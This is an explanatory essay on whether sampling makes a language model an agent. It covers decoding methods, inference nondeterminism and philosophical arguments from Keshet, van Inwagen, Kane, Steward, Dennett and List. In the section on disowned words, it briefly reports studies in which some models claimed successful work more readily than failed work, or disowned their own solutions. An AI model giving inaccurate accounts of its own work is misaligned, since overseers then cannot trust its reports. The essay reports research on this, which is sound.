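# Does sampling an output make a language model an agent?

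## How a language model's probabilities become a reply

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate and much simpler procedure, the sampler, then uses these probabilities to select one. A chatbot's reply is the result of hundreds of these selections, made one after another.

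Researchers and critics disagree about whether these systems are agents, meaning roughly that they steer outcomes toward goals, or only continue text plausibly. The sampler matters to this dispute because it turns many possible outputs into one, which is loosely what people do when they choose. Hardly anyone claims that a sampler by itself makes an agent, but it is harder to say what a sampler lacks and whether the system's behaviour, its training or the world it acts in could make up for it.

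### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word may be one token, while a rare surname takes several. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens.

A neural network then uses its parameters, which are numbers set during training, to compress all the tokens so far into one long list of numbers. (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.) Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get that token's score, or logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Only the differences between logits matter, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same probabilities as scores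 of 102, 101 and 100.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that every token gets a positive number and the numbers add up to 1. In practice the system usually divides the scores by another number first, the temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

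Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution.

Given the prompt "For lunch I had some", a network with a vocabulary of only three tokens might give "soup" a score of 2, "rice" a score of 1 and "fish" a score of 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponentials are taken, so the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 halves the scores and gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The last two sets each add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

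Temperature changes the tokens' relative probabilities but not their ranking. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes "soup" 7.4 times as probable as "rice", up from 2.7 times. As the temperature falls toward zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token, and as it grows without limit, the tokens become equally likely. At any temperature in between, every token keeps some chance of being chosen, including the tens of thousands of absurd ones in a real vocabulary.

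### Selecting one token

Aboulalaâ advises against the common phrase "predict the next best word". The network computes the whole distribution, and selecting a word from it is "a separate decision problem, with a loss function of its own". In statistics, a decision problem means finding a rule for choosing a single output from probabilities, and a loss function measures how bad each kind of error would be. Such a rule can be a one-line formula, so calling the selection a decision problem doesn't establish whether the model is an agent.

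Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, without a random draw. With the scores above, it picks "soup" at every temperature and on every run.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, is often sensible for a single token, but it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose "soup" has a probability of 0.67 and "rice" has 0.24. The most probable token after "soup" has a probability of 0.3, while the most probable token after "rice" has 0.9. The best two-token continuation starting with "soup" then has a probability of 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.20, and the best one starting with "rice" has 0.24 × 0.9, or about 0.22. Greedy decoding misses the more probable continuation because it has already chosen "soup". It also tends to produce dull text that gets stuck repeating itself, since each repetition makes the next more probable.

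The alternative is to draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line. On a line of length 1, "soup" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.67, "rice" the stretch from 0.67 to 0.91, and "fish" the rest. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.70 gives "rice", although "soup" was nearly three times as probable. The network fixes the lengths of the stretches before the draw, and the random number carries no information about language.

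Many implementations sample tokens in another way, called the Gumbel-max trick. The program divides each token's score by the temperature, adds an independent random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and takes the token with the largest total. Each token has the same chance of being chosen as it would if the program sampled from the probabilities directly. This matters a little for the question of agency, because taking the largest total looks more like preferring an option than drawing one at random does, but nobody could tell from the replies which method a system used.

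Drawing from the full distribution has its own trouble, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, as its "unreliable tail".<br>

The tail consists of tokens that make no sense in the context but still get a small probability, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. If the tail holds 3 percent of the probability, Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure, a reply of 500 tokens will contain about fifteen nonsensical tokens on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in four million. Even one can spoil everything after it, which is the reason for cutting off the tail before drawing a token.

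Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* includes the rescaling in its definition of the method. With k = 2 and temperature 1, "fish" is removed, and the probabilities of "soup" and "rice" rise to 0.73 and 0.27. With k = 1, top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding. The weakness of top-k is that k stays fixed while the number of good candidates varies. After "The capital of France is" there is one good candidate, so a k of 50 admits 49 poor ones, but after "The story begins with" there may be hundreds of good candidates, and the same k discards most of them.

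Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, fixes the amount of probability instead. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when the distribution is peaked and grows when it is flat. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method after comparing machine text with human text. Text from top-k sampling, or from methods that maximise probability, turned out to be too probable by the human standard, while text from unrestricted sampling was less probable than what people write. Tuning p brought the machine text level with the human text on this measure. Usual values of p lie between 0.9 and 0.95. A value of 0.85 shows the effect better in so small an example:

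| Temperature | soup | rice | fish | Tokens left at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | soup |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | soup, rice |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | soup, rice, fish |

In the top row, only one token remains. The system still runs a random draw, but the result is certain, as it is under greedy decoding. The same sampler with the same settings can therefore give a certain result at one token and a random one at the next, so there is no sharp line between systems that draw at random and systems that don't.

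People set these numbers largely by trial and error. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says this of temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common temperatures of 0.7 for factual tasks, 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing, and 0 for code and mathematics. By a temperature of 0, engineers mean greedy decoding. For *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, researchers ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.9, and Google's gemma-3-12b-it at a temperature of 1 with p = 0.95 and k = 64.

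Some developers have since stopped letting customers change these settings. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes the error message returned for any temperature other than the default of 1. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. In both cases something must still select each token, but the developer now controls the sampler instead of the customer.

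### From one token to a reply

Once the sampler has selected a token, the program appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. If the sampler selected "rice", the network now computes a new distribution for the token after "For lunch I had some rice". The program discards the alternative "soup", though that word could still come up later. The loop runs until the sampler selects a special token that marks the end of the text or the reply reaches a length limit.

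The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Sampling therefore departs from greedy decoding more than occasionally. If every step had the same probabilities as the lunch example at temperature 1, sampling would pick the top token ten times in a row less than 2 percent of the time. Unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 also produces whole passages with exactly the frequencies that the model implies, even though it picks one token at a time. Truncation and other temperatures lose this exact match but produce better text.

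### Base models, training by reward, and the word "agent"

The steps from scores through softmax to selection are the same however a model was trained, but the probabilities depend on the training. A base model is trained only to predict text. A training program works through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. High probability in such a model means typical, and Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the training objective refers to whether a statement is true. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually starts from a base model. A person, a second model that imitates human preferences or an automatic checker scores the model's answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Thinking Machines* (2025), on mathematical reasoning in language models, explains that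 the score typically applies to the text as a whole, even though the system produced it token by token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the basis of modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Some of the confusion about agents comes from the terminology of reinforcement learning, which describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy, so "model" and "policy" become interchangeable. The action space, or set of available actions, is by default the model's entire vocabulary, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement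 Learning on LLMs* (2026). This is true even for systems that use a web browser, since commands such as "Search" or "Click" are strings of ordinary tokens that other software reads and carries out. Some developers narrow the action space by blocking any token that would break a required format, and a few experimental systems choose among learned, more compact actions that a second model translates into tokens.

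Calling a model a policy tells us very little about it. A base model meets the definition as well as a reward-trained one does, because both give a probability for every token in every context. A loaded die also meets it, with the same probabilities in every situation, so agency has to mean more than being a policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal", which excludes the die but arguably includes a thermostat. The paper grants that deciding which systems qualify is notoriously difficult, and argues that any measurement of agency depends on the observer's frame of reference. Its definition is a reasonable place to start, but people disagree about what else agency requires.

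### The exchange of February 2026

On 26 February 2026, ngaylinn and pbloem disagreed on the social network Mastodon about whether language models make decisions. ngaylinn (2026) had come across papers that use the models for "autonomous decision making", and objected that they "don't weigh options and decide" but at best interpolate a reasonable-looking choice from examples of people choosing. pbloem (2026) replied that after reinforcement learning the models behave "much more like agents than next-token predictors". ngaylinn partly agreed, but saw no reason to expect that training for chat would carry over to other kinds of decisions.

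abucci (2026) then asked what "agent" meant here. pbloem was using it "in a behaviorist sense": put a system in an environment where it might do well or badly, such as a coding task, and observe what it does. For a chatbot under uncertainty, pbloem proposed asking whether it hedges over all the likely actions or picks one and sticks with it. abucci answered that going from many possible outputs to one makes no fundamental difference. Adding a sampling algorithm to a selection process, however complicated the algorithm, confers no agency, because that is a "small-world operation", one whose options are all laid down in advance.

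This reply slightly misses pbloem's point. He had attributed the difference to training, and a base model with a sampler also gives one answer per run, though perhaps a different one on the next. After an example about his birthday, he also wrote "That doesn't make it an agent", claiming only that settling on an answer makes a model more "agentic" than a statistical predictor.

The posts contain three views of what agency requires. In a remark about samplers, abucci says that a random draw is not a choice, whatever probabilities it draws from. ngaylinn's complaint that nothing weighs the options supports this view. pbloem thinks observers can infer agency, or degrees of it, from behaviour. abucci also holds that agency needs a large world, in which nobody can list the possible situations, actions and outcomes beforehand.

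## The case that a random draw is not a choice

On Mastodon, abucci gave little argument for the remark that a sampler confers no agency. Joseph Keshet, who works in electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Haifa, argues for it fully in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026). The paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Despite the title, most of the argument concerns meaning and responsibility, and Keshet discusses sampling only near the end.

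### Keshet's argument

Keshet reasons in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, which means taking an action as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models (the transformer is the network design behind most large language models) have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
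5. Transformer-based models are therefore not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

The demand for commitment comes from the way people assign blame. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, and the friend can ask her to answer for it. People don't normally blame someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure, because she hasn't committed herself to anything. Commitment also applies to future actions. A person who means to keep a promise can later see whether she kept it, and own up to the failure if she didn't.

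Intentionality here means being about something, and has little to do with intending. When a person thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality, because the thought means something to the person who has it. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about the temperature of the room, but it means nothing to the thermometer. Its intentionality is derived from that of the people who built the device and interpret the number. When the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, and it would be odd to call it mistaken.

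The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step, that language models are like the thermometer. Keshet supports this step partly by describing softmax, sampling and next-token training, in which he finds statistical regularities but no grasp of meaning. (He adds that sampling plays no part in training, which is wrong for training by reward.) He also draws on two older arguments. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a system can manipulate symbols by formal rules without understanding them. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked in 1990 how symbols could mean anything to a system in which each symbol connects only to other symbols. Many current models also take in images or sound, which might solve Harnad's problem, but Keshet replies that text still dominates what these models produce and that they underuse the images and sound.

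Describing softmax and sampling without mentioning meaning doesn't establish that the system has none. A physiologist could also describe a brain as cells that fire when their inputs cross a threshold, without using the word "meaning". Keshet says that he is neutral on what intentionality ultimately is, and he allows that a physical process may realise the intrinsic kind. His argument therefore depends on grounding, where philosophers disagree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it controversial whether the models can have even the intention to refer to what other speakers refer to. It suggests that inheriting human word use might not be enough for meaning unless a system has also acquired, "through learning or selection", functions that involve the world. That leaves open whether some kind of training could supply them. It is closer to Keshet on communication,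 finding that the models of its time arguably don't mean to tell anybody anything because they lack stable intentions and long-term plans.

Keshet argues that sampling is not choice, even though it can produce different replies to the same prompt, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". In his view, an act is free because it belongs to the agent, not because it is unpredictable. He extends this to reasoning models, including those that produce several candidate answers and keep the most likely or most consistent one, because nothing in that procedure recognises a reason as a reason.

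### Four objections, and what they leave standing

Keshet replies to four objections in an appendix. One draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. The objection is that if this practice predicts the system well, no further question about agency remains. Keshet replies that successful prediction is evidence about the predictor's method and does not settle whether the beliefs mean anything to the system.

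Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so that anything organised in the right way has the state, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. Keshet's reply is that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is true, but functionalists care about the organisation between input and output, and a lookup table with perfect answers wouldn't satisfy them. When Keshet does turn to internal organisation, he says that it is insufficient without intrinsic meaning and authorship, which is the point that a functionalist denies. (The philosopher Christian List sets conditions for free will that make no such demand.)

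Compatibilists think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, as long as actions have the right kind of cause, typically one that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, so his argument does not require indeterminism at any point. He says that models fail the compatibilist's test too, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour.

The last objection is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet points out that a model may write that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, so his argument depends on the missing capacity. Yet if a user pointed out the contradiction and the model withdrew one of the claims, Keshet would presumably call that a simulation of judgment as well. It is hard to think of any behaviour he would have to accept as counterevidence,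 which is a weakness in an argument about what a system can do.

Even if every step is sound, the argument supports only a conclusion about moral responsibility. A dog that digs up a flower bed has done something, and so has a toddler who empties a cupboard, though nobody holds either of them morally responsible. Abel and colleagues define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and both are agents under that definition. Keshet concludes that models are not subjects of moral responsibility, but in his abstract he makes the broader claim that none of the objections establishes "genuine agency". To support that claim, he would need a premise that every agent can commit itself, and his second step covers only the agents that do. Under the narrower conclusion, responsibility for what a model produces stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it.

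### Picking, choosing and the replay argument

Philosophers distinguished choosing from mere selecting long before language models existed. The best-known treatment is "Picking and Choosing" (1977) by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. They define choosing as taking one alternative when the taking is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition Sunstein quotes with admiration in *Picking vs. Choosing*. When the preferences are symmetrical, the person picks. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one. Another of her examples is a row of Campbell's soup cans in a supermarket, and she thought such cases were pervasive.

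*The Concept of Picking* says that a person manages to take a can by falling back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. That could describe the sampler's random number rather well. But the essay also distinguishes picking from holding a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. Before tossing a coin, a person decides to let it settle the matter and decides which side stands for which option. In a language model, the developer or the user has made both decisions before the model receives the prompt.

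Neither "choosing" nor "picking" fits the sampling step exactly. In the lunch example, "soup" had a probability of 0.67 and "rice" 0.24. Even if we treat these probabilities as preferences, a draw that lands on "rice" isn't a choice, because the preferences favoured "soup", and it isn't a pick, because the preferences weren't symmetrical. The nearest human equivalent is a raffle in which some options have more tickets than others. Greedy decoding is closer to choosing in the 1977 sense, because the difference between the options determines the result.

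A random draw is not a choice, then, if "choice" has this technical meaning. (The essay *Random Choices* uses the word more broadly. It says that people do make random choices, and that this ability saves us from the fate of Buridan's ass, which starved between a bundle of hay and a pail of water.) But someone who picks can still be an agent. The shopper wanted soup, walked to the shelf and had reasons for taking a can, even though taking that particular one was arbitrary. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether anything like the shopper's wanting lies behind the probabilities, and we can't tell that from the random draw.

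Peter van Inwagen's replay argument, in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), concerns a decision that matters more than which soup can a shopper takes. Alice must either tell the truth or lie. She tells the truth, and nothing in the past or in the laws of nature determined that she would. Now suppose that God returns the universe to its exact state just before the decision and lets events run forward again, a thousand times. Alice tells the truth in some replays and lies in others, and as the replays accumulate the proportions approach some fixed value, perhaps one half. An onlooker who had watched several hundred replays would conclude that the next result was a matter of chance. It then becomes hard to see how the original decision was up to Alice. Van Inwagen still thinks that people have free will. He calls it a mystery because he thinks determinism would rule it out and indeterminism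 seems to rule it out as well.

Anyone can carry out something close to this experiment with a language model. If a user submits "For lunch I had some" a thousand times at temperature 1, "soup" will come up 670 times, give or take 15 or so. Nobody would say that it was up to the model whether to write "soup" or "rice" on a particular run. This differs from Alice's case in that God restores everything, whereas a user who resubmits a prompt doesn't reset the random number generator.

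### Switching the draw off

An ordinary computer gets its "random" numbers from a formula called a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no apparent pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If a seed produces 0.70 in the lunch example, it will do so on every run, and the word will always be "rice". A user who fixes the seed therefore restores everything, as God does for Alice, and gets the same reply on every replay. Greedy decoding gives a repeatable reply without a seed.

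Fixing the random seed makes a model's output repeatable but doesn't change the network, which computes the same next-token distribution for the same text. If randomness made a model an agent, the model would stop being one when an engineer set a seed and become one again when she removed it, which hardly anyone would accept.

A language model's replies can vary even at a temperature of 0, where theory suggests they should repeat exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Engineers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that temperature and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed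 Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the network is working from different texts, so the replies can drift further apart.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. The order changes because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. The scores therefore shift very slightly with the traffic, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Many engineers blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the same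 multiplication on such a chip gave identical results a thousand times in a row. After the lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Making replies repeatable slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. It also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above 0. Without the new routines, a seed wouldn't guarantee this, because it fixes only the random numbers, and traffic would still change the probabilities the program applies them to.

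The 80 biographies of Feynman are a good reason to treat unpredictability as weak evidence of agency. A user couldn't have known which biography would appear, even though there was no random draw. The biographies varied because of other people's requests. If unpredictability were a mark of agency, a chatbot would be more of an agent on a server with irregular traffic than on one with steady traffic.

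Keshet's argument survives the test untouched. He even lists greedy decoding among the sampling strategies, although it draws nothing. His premises about meaning and ownership apply equally to a model with a fixed seed, so a reader could strike out the passage on sampling and the conclusion would follow as well as it did before. The title is right about sampling, then, but the case against agency has to come from elsewhere. (The test also removes only the randomness. Greedy decoding still selects one token out of many, and what that selection contributes is a separate matter.)

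### Whether agency needs an open future

The switch counts against the view that any randomness is enough. But Helen Steward and Robert Kane, philosophers who think indeterminism matters, both require more than randomness.

Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that agency itself is incompatible with determinism. This is stronger than the usual claim about free will or moral responsibility, and it covers many animals as well as people. When a dog gets up from the rug, Steward holds, the dog makes it the case at that moment that it gets up. If the laws of nature and the state of the world a million years ago had already fixed that the dog would get up, there would be nothing left for the dog to do, and its getting up would be just a stage in a process that passes through it. Since there obviously are agents, she concludes that the future must be open. She calls what agents do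 "settling", in a much stronger sense than pbloem meant by settling on an answer.

Kane's account starts from torn decisions. In *A Contemporary Introduction to Free Will* (2005), a book that Keshet cites, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to stop and get help and to reach her meeting. Kane suggests that such a conflict stirs up the brain enough for tiny undetermined events among the neurons to affect the outcome. She is trying to do both things at once, and each effort interferes with the other. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Chance therefore doesn't excuse her, just as it doesn't excuse a man who breaks a glass table on purpose, even if an undetermined twitch might have made him fail.

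This is also the best answer to van Inwagen. If the businesswoman's morning were replayed a thousand times, the replays might split evenly between the two outcomes, but each result would still be her own effort succeeding. Critics reply that nothing explains why one effort won in one replay and the other in the next, and that this is what "luck" means. The dispute is unresolved, but it has shifted from whether the outcome was open to whose effort produced it.

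A near tie between two tokens looks a little like a torn decision, but a pseudo-random generator can't by itself make the outcome open. It is a deterministic formula, and its seed fixes every number in advance. Programs often take the seed from an unpredictable physical event in the machine, but that puts any openness before the reply begins, and Steward requires it at the moment of action. An engineer could instead install a device that measures quantum events and produces a new number for every token. If quantum physics is indeterministic, each token would then be open until the sampler selected it. The text would have the same statistical character as before, so no reader could tell the difference.

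Even this device would hardly satisfy Kane or Steward. In Kane's businesswoman, the indeterminism arises from the struggle between two efforts. In the model, the network has finished its computation before the number arrives, and "soup" and "rice" are intervals on a line, not efforts. For Steward, the agent must settle what happens, and here a device would settle it. One could answer that the device is part of the system, as neural noise is part of a brain. That seems fair, but noise doesn't make a brain an agent, and the rest of the system would still have to supply the effort.

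If Steward is right, a model that runs on an ordinary pseudo-random generator isn't an agent, however it behaves. But her premise would also mean that people aren't agents if physics turns out to be deterministic. Compatibilists, whose view of free will Keshet shares, see no reason to accept that conclusion.

### Words that a model disowns

Keshet's claim that models have no unified perspective "from which outputs are generated as endorsed or disavowed" can be tested experimentally. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested something close to this on the company's Claude models.

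Jack Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident. This alone shows little, because an irrelevant word looks like a mistake to any reader. So Lindsey also changed the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. He had recorded the pattern of activations for the concept of bread, and he added it while the model was reading the sentence, before the answer, leaving the visible text the same. The model now tended to accept "bread" as intended, and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

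Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with several controls. He added the pattern for an unrelated word to check that the effect didn't come from interference as such. Adding the right pattern after the answer, during the question about it, didn't reduce the disavowals, so the timing mattered. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the intervention had garbled its input. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. He proposes that the effect comes from a circuit that compares the word in the answer with what the network had been about to predict.

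G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found similar behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. In one example, they asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, inserted an opening about haggis into its answer, and had it report whether someone else had written that opening. Across five topics, the probability that it reported an insertion ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the stored traces of the open-ended question with traces of a question about haggis itself, the probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. They chose these five topics because short insertions reliably triggered detection there, so the figures overstate how well the model detects insertions in general. The model's next-token distributions were also more concentrated when it was reading its own text than when it was reading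 another model's, a difference the base model did not show.

These results count against Keshet's description of how models produce outputs. He writes that each output comes from a computation "that does not involve self-reference or ownership", but at least some models run a computation that checks an output against their own earlier state. The check is unreliable, though. In a separate experiment, Lindsey added a concept to the model's activations and tested whether the model could notice and name it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and he stresses that failure remains the norm. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, flagged only 9 to 35 percent of inserted answers that went against its usual preferences, although it never flagged an answer of its own. Under the strongest prompting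 tested, it caught 95 percent of one kind of insertion.

Wang and colleagues also found that models often relied on surface cues, such as mismatched style or stray formatting. Some were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful solutions to a set of programming tasks. A person who denied writing most of her own work would be a poor example of someone answerable for it.

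When the comparison works, it seems to track whether a word agrees with what the network was about to produce. The network has no separate record of where a token came from, since the program appends a sampled word in the same way as one inserted by a researcher. If Lindsey's explanation is right, a rare word that the sampler drew from the tail of the distribution should also look like an intrusion, and the model might well disown it. The sampler's least predictable selections would then have the weakest claim to be the model's own.

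Keshet could accept all these findings and still deny that they amount to commitment. A person who disowns a remark may apologise or take it back in front of the people who heard it, and they can later hold her to that. A comparison between a word and a stored prediction involves none of this. But it does give disavowal a basis inside the system that researchers can find and alter, which a thermometer lacks.

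## The case that agency is read from behaviour

Lindsey had to alter a model's activations to find out whether it disowned a word. People judge one another and their pets on much less evidence. Anyone who watches a dog scratch at the back door, give up and try the front door will say that it wants to go out, though nobody has ever seen that wish. Some philosophers and engineers want to judge language models the same way, by what they do.

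### Somewhere to do well or badly

A trial such as pbloem's coding task is informative only if success is unlikely by accident. Coding meets this condition, since nearly all possible programs fail. Obstacles also make a trial more informative. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. With nothing in the way, the filings move straight to a magnet, as Romeo does to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but Romeo finds a way round a wall.

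The same contrast can show up in a coding task. A system that only writes plausible code may fix a bug at the first attempt because its training data included thousands of similar bugs, but if that attempt fails, it is no closer to a working fix. A system that reads the error message, tries something else and runs the tests again looks more like Romeo.

abucci thinks that nobody can judge whether a system "did well" in a coding environment. It's true that a program can pass every test and still be a bad program. But the trial doesn't need a complete account of good programming. It needs a candidate goal, such as getting the tests to pass, and a way to tell whether the system steers toward it.

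People who accept this much can still disagree about how behaviour bears on agency. Some might hold that behaviour defines agency, so that knowing everything a system would do settles whether it is an agent. Others might hold that behaviour is only evidence of agency, and can mislead. A third view is that a system is an agent if the best explanation of its behaviour has to treat it as one. These views can give different answers about two systems that behave identically in every situation. If behaviour defines agency, both are agents or neither is. If it is only evidence, one could be an agent and the other an imitation. The third view also allows them to differ, provided that the explanation covers how the behaviour is produced.

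pbloem holds the evidential view. He told abucci that agent-like behaviour is "not proof of agenticity, but there are things we can observe".

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work is the usual starting point for the other two views. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, someone who takes the physical stance traces the voltages in its circuits, and someone who takes the design stance reads its program and assumes that it works as written. Both methods are too slow for a person playing against it. A player who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and so expects it to capture an undefended queen. The player can make this prediction quickly, without examining the circuits or code, and it is usually right.

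Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can predict in useful detail, and over a wide range of cases, by taking this third stance. This standard is demanding because the stance has to help us predict what the system does. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still need Newton's laws to explain why its path is a parabola.

Dennett also had a reply to people who look inside a machine, find only mechanism and conclude that it isn't an agent. A human body has roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out agency, there would be no human agents either. This is a reply to anyone who argues only from the simplicity of softmax or the sampler, but not to Keshet, who doesn't object to mechanism as such.

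### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett and sets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: the system can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

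He explains causal control with a committee vote. His intention to vote "yes" causes his arm to go up, because he wouldn't raise it without the intention, and with the intention he would raise it in similar circumstances too. The exact pattern of firing neurons doesn't pass this test, since he would also have raised his arm with a slightly different pattern. For an AI system, the corresponding question is whether its actions vary with something like its goals or can be explained only by the fine detail of the computation.

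Dennett's definition can make agency seem to depend on the observer. List would rather treat explanatory success as an indicator of a real capacity, just as a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much.

He insists on alternative possibilities but doesn't require an indeterministic algorithm, because he thinks what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the exact state of every circuit in a deterministic computer, only one thing can happen next. A description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail, so it fits many exact states, and different states can lead to different actions. The system can therefore have several options at the level of agency even though its circuits are deterministic.

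In the lunch example with a fixed seed, the state of the machine determines that the next word will be "rice". Given only the prompt and the model's probabilities, "soup" is also possible. But a loaded die also has several possible results if we leave out the details of the throw, so possibilities of this kind are common. List's account depends mostly on its first condition, because explaining an action by a system's goals already treats the system as choosing among options. On this account, any system whose actions warrant that kind of explanation therefore has alternatives too.

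List also doesn't require unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant, but the choice is still his. An agent who acts for intelligible reasons should be fairly easy to predict, which complements what the 80 biographies of Feynman suggested.

He thinks we have good reasons to view many current AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, where a belief represents how things are and a desire represents how they should be. He acknowledges that a language model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, which counts against stable beliefs, and he agrees that whether such models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. He isn't troubled that chatbots act only when prompted, because their agency might lie dormant between prompts, like that of a hibernating animal.

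On such thin definitions, even a thermostat has a belief and a desire. List avoids this result by attributing free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent explains more than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test. He thinks a simple chess computer fails too, because a rule that maps each position to a move explains its play equally well. He concedes in a footnote that this rule may still rely on the computer having a goal, if nobody can state the rule without mentioning what the computer maximises. This is a difficulty for him because he gives no measure of when one explanation is better than another.

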